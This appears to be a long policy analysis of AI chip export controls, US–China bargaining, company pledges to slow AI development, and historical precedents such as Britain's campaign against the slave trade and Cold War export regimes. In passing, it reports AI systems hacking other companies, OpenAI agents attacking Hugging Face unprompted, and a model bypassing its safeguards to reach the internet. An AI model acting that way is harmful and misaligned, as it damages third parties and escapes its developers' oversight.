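China's dependence on foreign chips gives suppliers leverage. CNAS (2026) argued in May that chip production had become the main constraint on building AI data centres, which increased American leverage. While factories can't meet demand, an American company that loses a Chinese customer can sell the same chips to someone else, so refusing sales costs little. Washington might do better to use this period to win a verified limit than to extend its lead by a few more months.

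### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China can also restrict supplies. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

On 30 September the United States published its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths. These would have covered foreign products with as little as 0.1 per cent of their value in Chinese rare earths, and China would have reviewed exports for use in advanced chips case by case. The United States claims authority over Taiwanese chips because they are made with American technology, and China was now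 making a similar claim based on materials.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027.

China's retaliation therefore succeeded against only one rule. The truce left the main chip controls of October 2022 in place, and the United States announced its rental rule six days after the extension took effect. China had shown that it could hurt the United States in response to additional controls, but not that it could force the United States to give up the controls that Washington valued most.

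Retaliation adds to e, the cost of enforcement, in the leader's break-even condition. If B is 60 and r is 20, raising e from 15 to 25 raises the chance of success that the leader needs from 58 to 75 per cent. China's threat to restrict materials will weaken somewhat if other countries build refineries, but that takes years. China and the United States are each trying to reduce their dependence before the other does. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, which helps explain why Beijing relies on materials to push back.

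### Strain among allies

China can also retaliate against a supplier's partners, which may be less able to resist. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared that the company would move technology and production abroad. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries faced shortages of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands might expect similar retaliation if it stopped servicing the lithography machines that China already has, although the Nexperia dispute was not about AI.

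American rules cause friction too. Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rental rule. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a similar requirement for the Emirates, with exceptions for approved organisations. Israeli companies that design advanced chips can no longer qualify as "authorized" designers, and the law firm expects immediate disruption for those without a separate approval.

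Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter licensing. This may well make governments check their data centres more carefully. However, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries it singles out as diversion risks, were already members of China's AI cooperation organisation. If they decide that American chips come with too many conditions, they would have a reason to welcome Huawei's chips later, though Huawei can't yet supply nearly as many.

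### Time bought or a rival supply chain hastened

Supporters say the controls have delayed China's progress. The American share of new computing power has risen since 2022, Huawei still makes a small fraction of what Nvidia does, and Chinese developers still smuggle or rent chips they can't buy. Critics say the controls have sped up the development of a rival supply chain by giving Chinese companies a guaranteed market and their government a reason to fund substitutes. Both could be right, because a policy can hold China back for five years and still leave it less dependent on foreign chips after ten.

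China's wish for self-reliance is weak evidence for the critics because it predates the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. The critics need to show that the controls imposed in October 2022 sped up China's progress, but nobody can observe how fast China would have progressed without them.

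Comparing products would help show whether the controls hastened substitution. If they did, Chinese suppliers should have gained most on the items that foreign companies stopped selling, such as EUV lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, and less on similar items that China could still import. If Chinese companies instead remain stuck on the restricted items while improving elsewhere, the controls are probably still delaying them. Epoch's forecast for Huawei offers a test because it depends heavily on foreign memory. If Huawei's output rose well above 4 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 using Chinese memory, that would strongly support the critics.

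The rental rule offers an earlier test. If officials enforce it after 17 February 2027 and Chinese models fall from six months behind to nine or ten, chips were holding their developers back and the controls can gain more time. If the lag hardly changes, researchers would need to find out why, because the result would be evidence of a rival supply chain only if Chinese developers had replaced the lost chips with their own, rather than relying more on distillation and better algorithms.

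## Whether the United States would limit itself and keep enforcing

The rental rule will show how much China depends on foreign chips only if American officials keep enforcing it after February 2027, and they may not want to. A state that imposes global limits has to refuse sales abroad and also restrict its own companies. The US government's conduct in 2025 and 2026 is the best guide to whether it would do either.

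### Exceptions for sale

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits. In August it let Nvidia sell the H20 and AMD sell the MI308 there in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argued that such a fee does nothing for security, because if the chips were too dangerous for China to have, they would be just as dangerous after Washington took its share.

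On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese companies could buy the much better H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, calls this a "pay-to-play scheme" and describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. Just before the announcement, the Justice Department arrested two businessmen in an investigation into smuggling H200s and other chips to China.

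Supporters of the sales wanted American technology to spread as widely as possible and hoped that Chinese companies would come to depend on it. That argument has some force, because a country that buys its chips is easier to pressure later than one that makes them. But speakers at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* doubted that sales would slow China's effort to make its own chips. One speaker, Rush Doshi, said that Washington had asked for nothing in exchange for the H20 or the H200, and that China had not even requested the H20. He attributed the H200 decision largely to lobbying. If Washington had been trying to gain leverage, it would presumably have asked for something in return.

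The US government also stood to receive little money from the sales. Officials had approved about 880,000 AI chips for China by May 2026. If all of them had sold for $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, the government's quarter of the revenue would have been $5.5 billion. That is less than 1 per cent of what Goldman Sachs expected the largest American technology companies to invest that year. China bought few H200s, so the sales are better evidence of American preferences than of China's chip supply.

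A government that can sell exceptions gives up fees when it enforces the limits instead, which discourages enforcement just as Chinese retaliation does. Selling exceptions also undermines the trade Goldstein and Salib wanted, chips for a slowdown, because Washington can't offer Beijing chips that it has already agreed to sell.

| Date | Decision | Effect on foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Restricts the H20 | Tighter |
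| May 2025 | Drops the AI Diffusion Framework | Looser |
| August 2025 | Licenses the H20 and MI308 for 15 per cent | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announces H200 sales for 25 per cent | Looser |
| June 2026 | Makes Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its newest models | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented chips | Tighter |

The direction has changed twice in under two years. None of the six decisions limited what an American company could train.

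### The White House accord

The administration's allies first tried to prevent regulation at home, with a ten-year ban on state AI rules in Trump's 2025 tax bill. Amodei opposed the ban as "too blunt" in a newspaper article, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law limits what they can build.

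On 29 September 2026, after several AI systems had hacked other companies' computers, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing.

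The one-page text commits each company to monitoring its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, bringing in an outside auditor, and putting a board committee in charge of fixing any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

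The accord covers training as well as release, so an auditor might find a problem before a model reached the public. But it sets no ceiling, and no official can use it to stop a training run. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still lead to binding rules, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

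### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington that September. They agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump was in China for a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. VOA reports that Trump said there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch carefully.

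A president who opposes globalist regulation might still accept limits that Americans wrote and imposed on others. His objection to "anything to control or stifle" AI is a bigger obstacle, because a ceiling on training is such a control. His remarks also suggest a low value for B, the leader's gain from limits that hold everywhere, because someone who thinks AI is almost completely good will not expect limits on it to prevent much harm.

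The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it.

The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance. The promise also requires little of either leader, since neither has much reason to let a machine start a war without him.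 It shows that the two governments can agree on a shared danger, but it doesn't show that either would give up an advantage to avoid one.

Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On his account, then, the safety rule the two presidents had agreed on left the AI race unchanged.

### The laboratories call for limits

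American AI companies have asked for more restraint than the government has. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors faster, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

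Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the first step, the only one Anthropic committed to alone, lets others watch the company without slowing it down. The second step would need the government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

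Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every leading company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the two stricter measures. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A government agency could also block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei has not proposed values for those levels.

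He prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power. Such thresholds may suit a domestic regulator, which can order a company to hand over a model for testing. They would be awkward for a state trying to enforce limits abroad, because it can count chips from outside but can't measure a model's capabilities without access to the model.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They want society to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. They also want common standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed way to measure the gap between human and machine intelligence.

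### What the companies have given up

Both companies have also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its highly capable models in September, after one bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

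WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial, because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, Anthropic put between an eighth and a quarter of the national lead at risk. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even after losing six weeks, a company working at double speed would make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller internal research has continued during the delay.

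Anthropic is also testing its own 14-day waiting period, which is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants the law to impose. He presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two new leading models in November, the same month it postponed training the next one.

Like Olson's taxpayers, a company can sincerely support a law that requires more than the company does voluntarily. Suppose that delaying alone would cost a company 10 in lost business and reduce the danger to it by 1, while a delay by every company would cost it 2 and reduce the danger by 5. The company would lose 9 by acting alone and gain 3 from a law requiring every company to delay, so it would support the law but refuse to go first.

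A company that didn't care about the danger could support the same law. It would still lose 2 from the delay, but if the law also brought it 4 in business from weaker competitors, it would gain 2 overall. So a company's public support for regulation doesn't show whether it cares about the danger.

### Danger or commercial interest

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was stoking fear to get rules written to suit its own business. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed. He judged from long experience of corporate spin that the company's leaders meant what they said. He also relayed a commentator's opposite complaint, that the leaders were sincere and therefore hypocritical to keep building AI.

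Some details of Amodei's proposals fit Sacks's accusation badly. The rules would apply only to leading developers, whereas a company that wanted to keep out newcomers would want them to bind small firms too. Amodei also wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules, and wants states to be free to pass tougher laws. Other details fit it well. He backs tighter chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he writes that good safety practices help the company recruit, which pushes its rivals to copy them.

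Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward restraint, because the essay announcing the delay also described how quickly Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that traders noticed this passage and that shares in several software companies fell.

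Fear and interest are probably both motives, and Amodei's strategy depends on their leading to the same actions. They would conflict if a limit made Anthropic lose its lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by everyone, including China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause that also bound those states would remove that reason, so his answer would show how much weight he gives his other reasons.

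### Why others might not believe the leader

Even a government that sincerely wanted limits would have to convince other states that it would keep to them after its rivals had fallen behind. Wagman's test for compliance assumes that a state caught cheating loses what it hoped to gain. A leader whose rivals have no chips would keep its gain even if everyone saw the breach. It would therefore stay within the limits only if

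**L > G**

where G is its gain from breaking them and L is the harm other states could do to it in return. Suppose G is 30. At first L might be 70, because rivals could restart their own programmes, so the leader complies. After years without advanced chips, the rivals could do it only 10 of harm, and the leader would be 20 better off breaking its word. The more effectively the limits hold back the rivals, the less they restrain the leader.

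The United States could make its promise more believable by continuing to depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Chinese rare earths. Washington is trying to reduce all these dependencies for good reasons, such as the risk of a war over Taiwan, but each success would lower L. Letting foreign inspectors into American data centres would help others detect a breach but not punish one.

Other states also have to believe that the policy will last. Suppose the Netherlands would lose 30 by giving up a Chinese customer for good, and would gain 10 for each year that the limits stayed in force. If q is the chance that Washington keeps the policy from one year to the next, the expected number of years is 1/(1 − q), and joining pays when

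**10/(1 − q) > 30, so q > 2/3**

With q at one half, the Dutch could expect two years of limits and a net loss of 10. Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Framework after four months, and the ban on the H20 lasted about as long. The same president imposed and reversed the H20 ban, so the change didn't require an election. Chatham House warned that if Washington undermined its own security case, it would struggle to ask the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for such sacrifices again.

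Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. As introduced, the AI Overwatch bill would let Congress review and block large chip sales to China, as it can with arms sales. That would make it harder for a president to sell exceptions. A later Congress could repeal the law, but that takes longer than it takes a president to change policy.

### What a change in Washington would look like

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI bills have largely stalled under Republicans, who followed Trump's lead. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. Their leaders have promised to act on voters' worries about AI, and one member, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

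Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. A binding federal limit before then would therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes. Those votes are possible, because some conservatives also want to slow AI down. Littlejohn, writing from a conservative think tank, argues in *Society Is Not Software* that the burden of proof belongs to those who would remake society, since institutions are easier to break than to rebuild.

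Voters may be moving the same way. The publisher's introduction to Littlejohn's essay presents the November referendums on data centres as a call for a slowdown, and Stanton reports that the midterms showed that voters were "unhappy about AI". This is weak evidence that voters would support global limits. People may vote against a data centre because of its noise or their electricity bills, and those unhappy about AI may worry more about their jobs than about a catastrophe. Few were probably thinking about whether the United States should give up a lead over China.

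So far, the US government has sometimes accepted losses to maintain controls that protect an American advantage, but it has left restraint at home to the companies. The antitrust exemption would be an early sign of change, because it would let willing companies slow down together without forcing any to do so. A law that let officials stop an American training run would be much stronger evidence, especially if they used it against a company that was ahead of its Chinese competitors. China and the chip-supplying states would also care whether the next president kept that law.

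## What earlier cases and experiments show

The United States has changed its chip policy within months, but a dominant state can keep up a costly policy for much longer. From 1807 to 1867, under governments of both main parties, Britain stayed out of the Atlantic slave trade and tried to make other countries do the same. It had to restrain itself and police others, as a state that imposed AI limits would.

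### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain dominated the slave trade when Parliament banned British participation in 1807. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar with slave labour. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates Britain's average annual loss from 1808 to 1867.

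| Source of loss | Share of British national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic effort | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
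| Published total | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference from the published total equals the loss of exports to West Africa, so the total may leave that item out because it overlaps with supplies to slave traders.

On either total, restraint cost Britain more than thirty times as much as enforcement. Britain spent a smaller share of national income on enforcement by the navy, courts and diplomats than the 0.23 per cent that rich countries averaged on untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, with the heaviest losses from disease in the squadron off West Africa.

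Much of Britain's economic loss came from competitors that did not follow its example. In the 35 years after abolition, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of world sugar fell to 15 per cent by 1850. An AI leader that held back alone would also fear losing ground to its competitors.

The law of the sea protected foreign merchant ships from searches in peacetime, so to suppress the slave trade Britain needed treaties that let each country's navy search the other's ships. The United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had all agreed in principle to end the trade by 1826, but they resisted giving Britain effective powers of search. Slavers sailed under whichever flag the British navy couldn't search, often the American one. Policing at sea was close to a weakest-link good, since one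 such flag undid much of what the treaties achieved. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic each decade, only about a third fewer than in the 1790s.

In suppressing the slave trade, Britain used force against weak countries but backed down when strong ones resisted. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's agreement, and three years later Portugal accepted a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave in within months. But Britain gave way in 1841 when the United States objected to British officers checking ships that flew the American flag, and again in 1858 over searches near Cuba. In 1845 it suspended a search agreement with France because of French public anger. France freed its slaves in 1848 for its own reasons, and the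 United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862, during the Civil War.

Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with about 80 per cent of the eventual elimination of the Atlantic slave trade. Patrols alone didn't achieve this. The trade to Brazil and Cuba ended only when the authorities there, under British pressure, enforced import bans on their own territory, where the British navy could not enforce them.

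Britain also relied on treaties to suppress the slave trade. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes them as one of the first international treaty regimes, spanning Europe, the Americas, the Arab world and Africa. Britain used force partly to get other states to sign. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from this case that governments should use force sparingly, but warns that the alternatives are unlikely to be easy.

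Kaufmann and Pape find that the campaign brought Britain no noticeable gain in wealth or power, so its motives don't fit the usual form of Olson's theory, which counts material benefits. Vi, the value of the good to the state that provides it, came instead from what some voters wanted. These voters were mainly Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England and saw slavery as part of the corruption of their own society. After 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. The two main parties' vote shares were never more than 16 points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither party could safely ignore them.

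Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols. The two explanations are compatible, because Dissenters cared so much out of conviction, while politicians who cared less went along because elections were close.

The abolitionists lost when their cause conflicted with lower sugar prices. In 1846 Parliament stopped favouring sugar from British colonies, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the peak of the 1780s. British consumers were helping to pay for a trade that their navy was trying to stop. Similarly, the US government approved chip sales to China while prosecuting smugglers.

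Kaufmann and Pape know of no other clear case of a state sacrificing as much for a moral cause abroad as Britain did to suppress the slave trade. A state leading in AI would not need to be as selfless, because a catastrophe could harm its own citizens. But it might have to give up advanced AI, and with it some of the strength it needed to enforce the limits. Britain, by contrast, suffered losses in its West Indian sugar trade but still had the navy that enforced the ban.

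### Nuclear weapons and their suppliers

The United States kept its own nuclear weapons while pressing its allies not to build any. Its inducements included a promise to defend them, which it could threaten to withdraw. In the 1970s South Korea began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold reactor financing and reconsider the wider relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

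Both governments depended on American protection. Washington had less success with more independent states, such as France and Israel, and it sometimes put other priorities first. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over the country's nuclear programme, but resumed the aid after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that threats of American sanctions mostly deterred countries that depended on the United States, and that the sanctions Washington imposed usually failed because the countries that ignored its threats were the least vulnerable.

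Suppliers have also agreed on nuclear export rules without a treaty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states met in London the following year and founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its rules in 1978. Each government applies them through its own export law, and the group decides by consensus.

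The Nuclear Suppliers Group is probably the closest precedent for a coalition of chip suppliers, but its seven founders included the Soviet Union. Both superpowers wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small, and the export rules did not require either to give up any weapons. They needed separate treaties to limit their own arsenals. The group was also backed by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with international inspectors to check that buyers used what they bought for peaceful purposes.

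The Nuclear Suppliers Group's informality made it easier for the United States, its leading member, to change the rules. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States wanted closer ties with India. An AI coalition with informal rules could face similar requests whenever its largest member wanted to please a partner.

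### Export controls on the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), the Cold War model for Chung's proposed coalition, had no founding treaty either. It began work in Paris in 1950, and its members came to include Japan and almost all of NATO. They agreed unanimously on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each enforced the lists under its own laws.

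The United States pushed for longer lists of restricted exports and lost relatively little trade as a result, while Western European countries had more to lose. A 1951 American law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents granted exceptions. The members shortened the lists in 1954, and in 1957 Britain stopped applying stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union.

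Washington later tried to go further alone. In June 1982 President Reagan barred foreign companies from using American technology to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The legal idea resembled the foreign direct product rule that now covers chips made in Taiwan. European governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban that November. Allied companies may find it hard to defy Washington on their own, as TSMC found with Huawei, but in 1982 the European companies had their governments' support.

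Evasion was another problem. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Congress punished both companies in 1988, after the machines had arrived.

The Soviet Union fell well behind in computing, and COCOM's export controls probably contributed, though the planned economy had many other problems. By the 1970s Soviet-bloc countries were building copies of IBM computers. The Soviet Union also kept up in nuclear weapons, which mattered most to the West. Like the chip controls on China, COCOM could delay a powerful rival but could not hold it below a fixed level. COCOM was dissolved in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

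### Blacklists and access to banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, has had more success without a treaty. Its members agree on standards, assess one another and publish lists of countries with serious failings.

In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force named 15 countries and territories as "non-cooperative" in fighting money laundering, and over two years it listed 23. By October 2006 it had removed all of them, after they passed new laws or set up new agencies. Most were small, but they included Russia, which came off the list in 2002.

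A listing works mainly through private banks. When a country appears on the list, foreign banks treat customers from that country as risky, ask them more questions, delay their payments or close their accounts. Banks and the listed countries therefore bear much of the cost of enforcement, and the governments that run the system bear little. Access to finance is the selective incentive, and it is especially strong because trade needs payments every day, whereas a country cut off from new chips can keep using its old ones for years.

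The system is weaker against governments that are already isolated, because they have less banking business to lose. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the blacklist for years. Checking that a country has passed a law is also easier than checking that its police and banks apply it. Under an AI version, countries might therefore set up many new licensing offices but inspect few large training runs.

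FATF treated the leading state more leniently. In 2016 its assessors faulted the United States for letting people hide behind anonymous companies, but FATF did not put the country on a list. Powerful members can tolerate such leniency in rules against money laundering, but a similar exemption would undermine AI limits.

### Who paid for NATO

Olson's theory also predicts that the larger members of a group will pay a disproportionate share of the cost of a shared good. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tested this on NATO, whose military strength is meant to deter attacks on every member. They ranked 14 members by national income and by the percentage of it they spent on defence in 1964. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. It was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level on a one-tailed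 test for a positive correlation.

By their figures, the United States had about 60 per cent of the members' combined income but about 71 per cent of their military spending. It spent 9 per cent of its income on defence, while Luxembourg, the smallest member, spent 1.7 per cent. This is the "exploitation" of the great by the small that Olson expected, although some of the American spending served purposes outside NATO.

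With only 14 countries, a single one can change the correlation a lot. Portugal, the second smallest, spent 7.7 per cent while it was fighting independence movements in Africa. Leaving out Portugal raises the correlation to about 0.73, while leaving out only the United States lowers it to 0.36. Olson and Zeckhauser used Portugal's war in Angola to show that countries pay more when their forces also serve national aims. A chip supplier might likewise enforce AI limits more willingly if the same rules protected its own technology from theft.

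They also noticed that a treaty can weaken a leader's bargaining position. Once the United States had promised to defend every member, it could no longer threaten to leave an ally undefended for spending too little. A leader that provided AI limits could not make that threat with or without a treaty, though it could still withhold chips.

Extreme danger may reduce free riding. As American forces grew between 1941 and 1944, Britain kept up its war effort instead of leaving more of the fighting to the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that countries in such danger would use their allies' help to become safer rather than to save money. If governments came to see AI as an equally serious threat, more of them might do their share.

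Later research found little sign of this unequal burden in NATO after the late 1960s, though it seems to have returned after 2002. Large countries might also spend more on defence for reasons unrelated to alliances. Oneal and Whatley (1996) pointed out in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953--88* that researchers had rarely checked whether the same pattern held among countries without allies. If it does, the 1964 figures are weaker evidence of free riding than they appear.

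### Tests on world trade

Scholars have mostly tested hegemonic stability theory on trade, with mixed results. In a 1976 article, Krasner compared the distribution of power with the openness of world trade in six periods since 1820. The theory fitted 1820–79, 1880–1900 and 1945–60, but not 1900–13, 1919–39 or the years after 1960.

In a 1983 study of nineteenth-century European tariffs, Timothy McKeown found that Britain made little effort to get other countries to lower their tariffs. He suggested that booms and slumps explained tariff levels better than British power did. In the same century, Britain spent decades bullying smaller countries into ending the slave trade. Its power can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both policies. British voters and politicians wanted to end the slave trade more than they wanted lower tariffs abroad.

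Edward Mansfield found in a 1992 statistical study that trade made up the largest share of world output when power was highly concentrated or widely spread, and the smallest share in between. That loosely fits Hausken and Plümper's expectation of a gap between a leader's decline and the start of joint leadership. But Britain and the United States are the only plausible hegemons in modern history, so these tests rest on very few independent cases. Trade is also a doubtful test if, as Conybeare argued, it is not a public good.

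### Privileged groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can create a privileged group and compare it with an ordinary one. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2007) did this with 81 people in Amsterdam, who played in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared project, keeping the rest.

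In ordinary groups, each contributed token paid 0.5 tokens to each of the three members. The contributor therefore lost 0.5 tokens, but the group received 1.5 in total. In privileged groups, each contributed token paid 1.5 tokens to one strong player and 0.5 to each of the other two. The strong player would therefore earn the most by contributing all 20 of its tokens, whatever the others did.

In some sessions, players could see what the others had contributed and then punish them. Each punishment point took one token from the punisher and three from the target. The table gives averages per round.

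| | Ordinary, no punishment | Ordinary, punishment | Privileged, no punishment | Privileged, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's contribution, out of 60 | 12.6 | 47.2 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Strong player's contribution, out of 20 | – | – | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| Each other player's contribution, out of 20 | 4.2 | 15.7 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| Strong player's earnings | – | – | 42.0 | 52.4 |
| Each other player's earnings | 22.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 24.2 |

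Without a punishment option, the results largely supported Olson. Privileged groups contributed about twice as much as ordinary ones. Nearly all of the difference came from the strong player, while the others mostly free-rode. But the strong player held back about three tokens a round, even though this lowered its own earnings. It tended to contribute less after the others had contributed little, apparently in retaliation. A leading state may likewise refuse to provide something that would be worth the cost to it because it resents those who won't help.

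Punishment removed the privileged groups' advantage. Ordinary groups with punishment contributed more on average than privileged ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. They contributed the full amount in 35.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 6.7 per cent for privileged groups.

The payoffs may explain why the weaker players resisted. If only the strong player contributes its 20 tokens, all three players end up with 30. If everyone contributes everything, the strong player gets 90 and the other two still get 30 each. The weaker players could reasonably feel they were being punished for not making someone else richer. After being punished, players who had contributed nothing raised their contributions only about half as much in privileged groups as in ordinary groups. The strong players also punished with little regard to how much each target had contributed.

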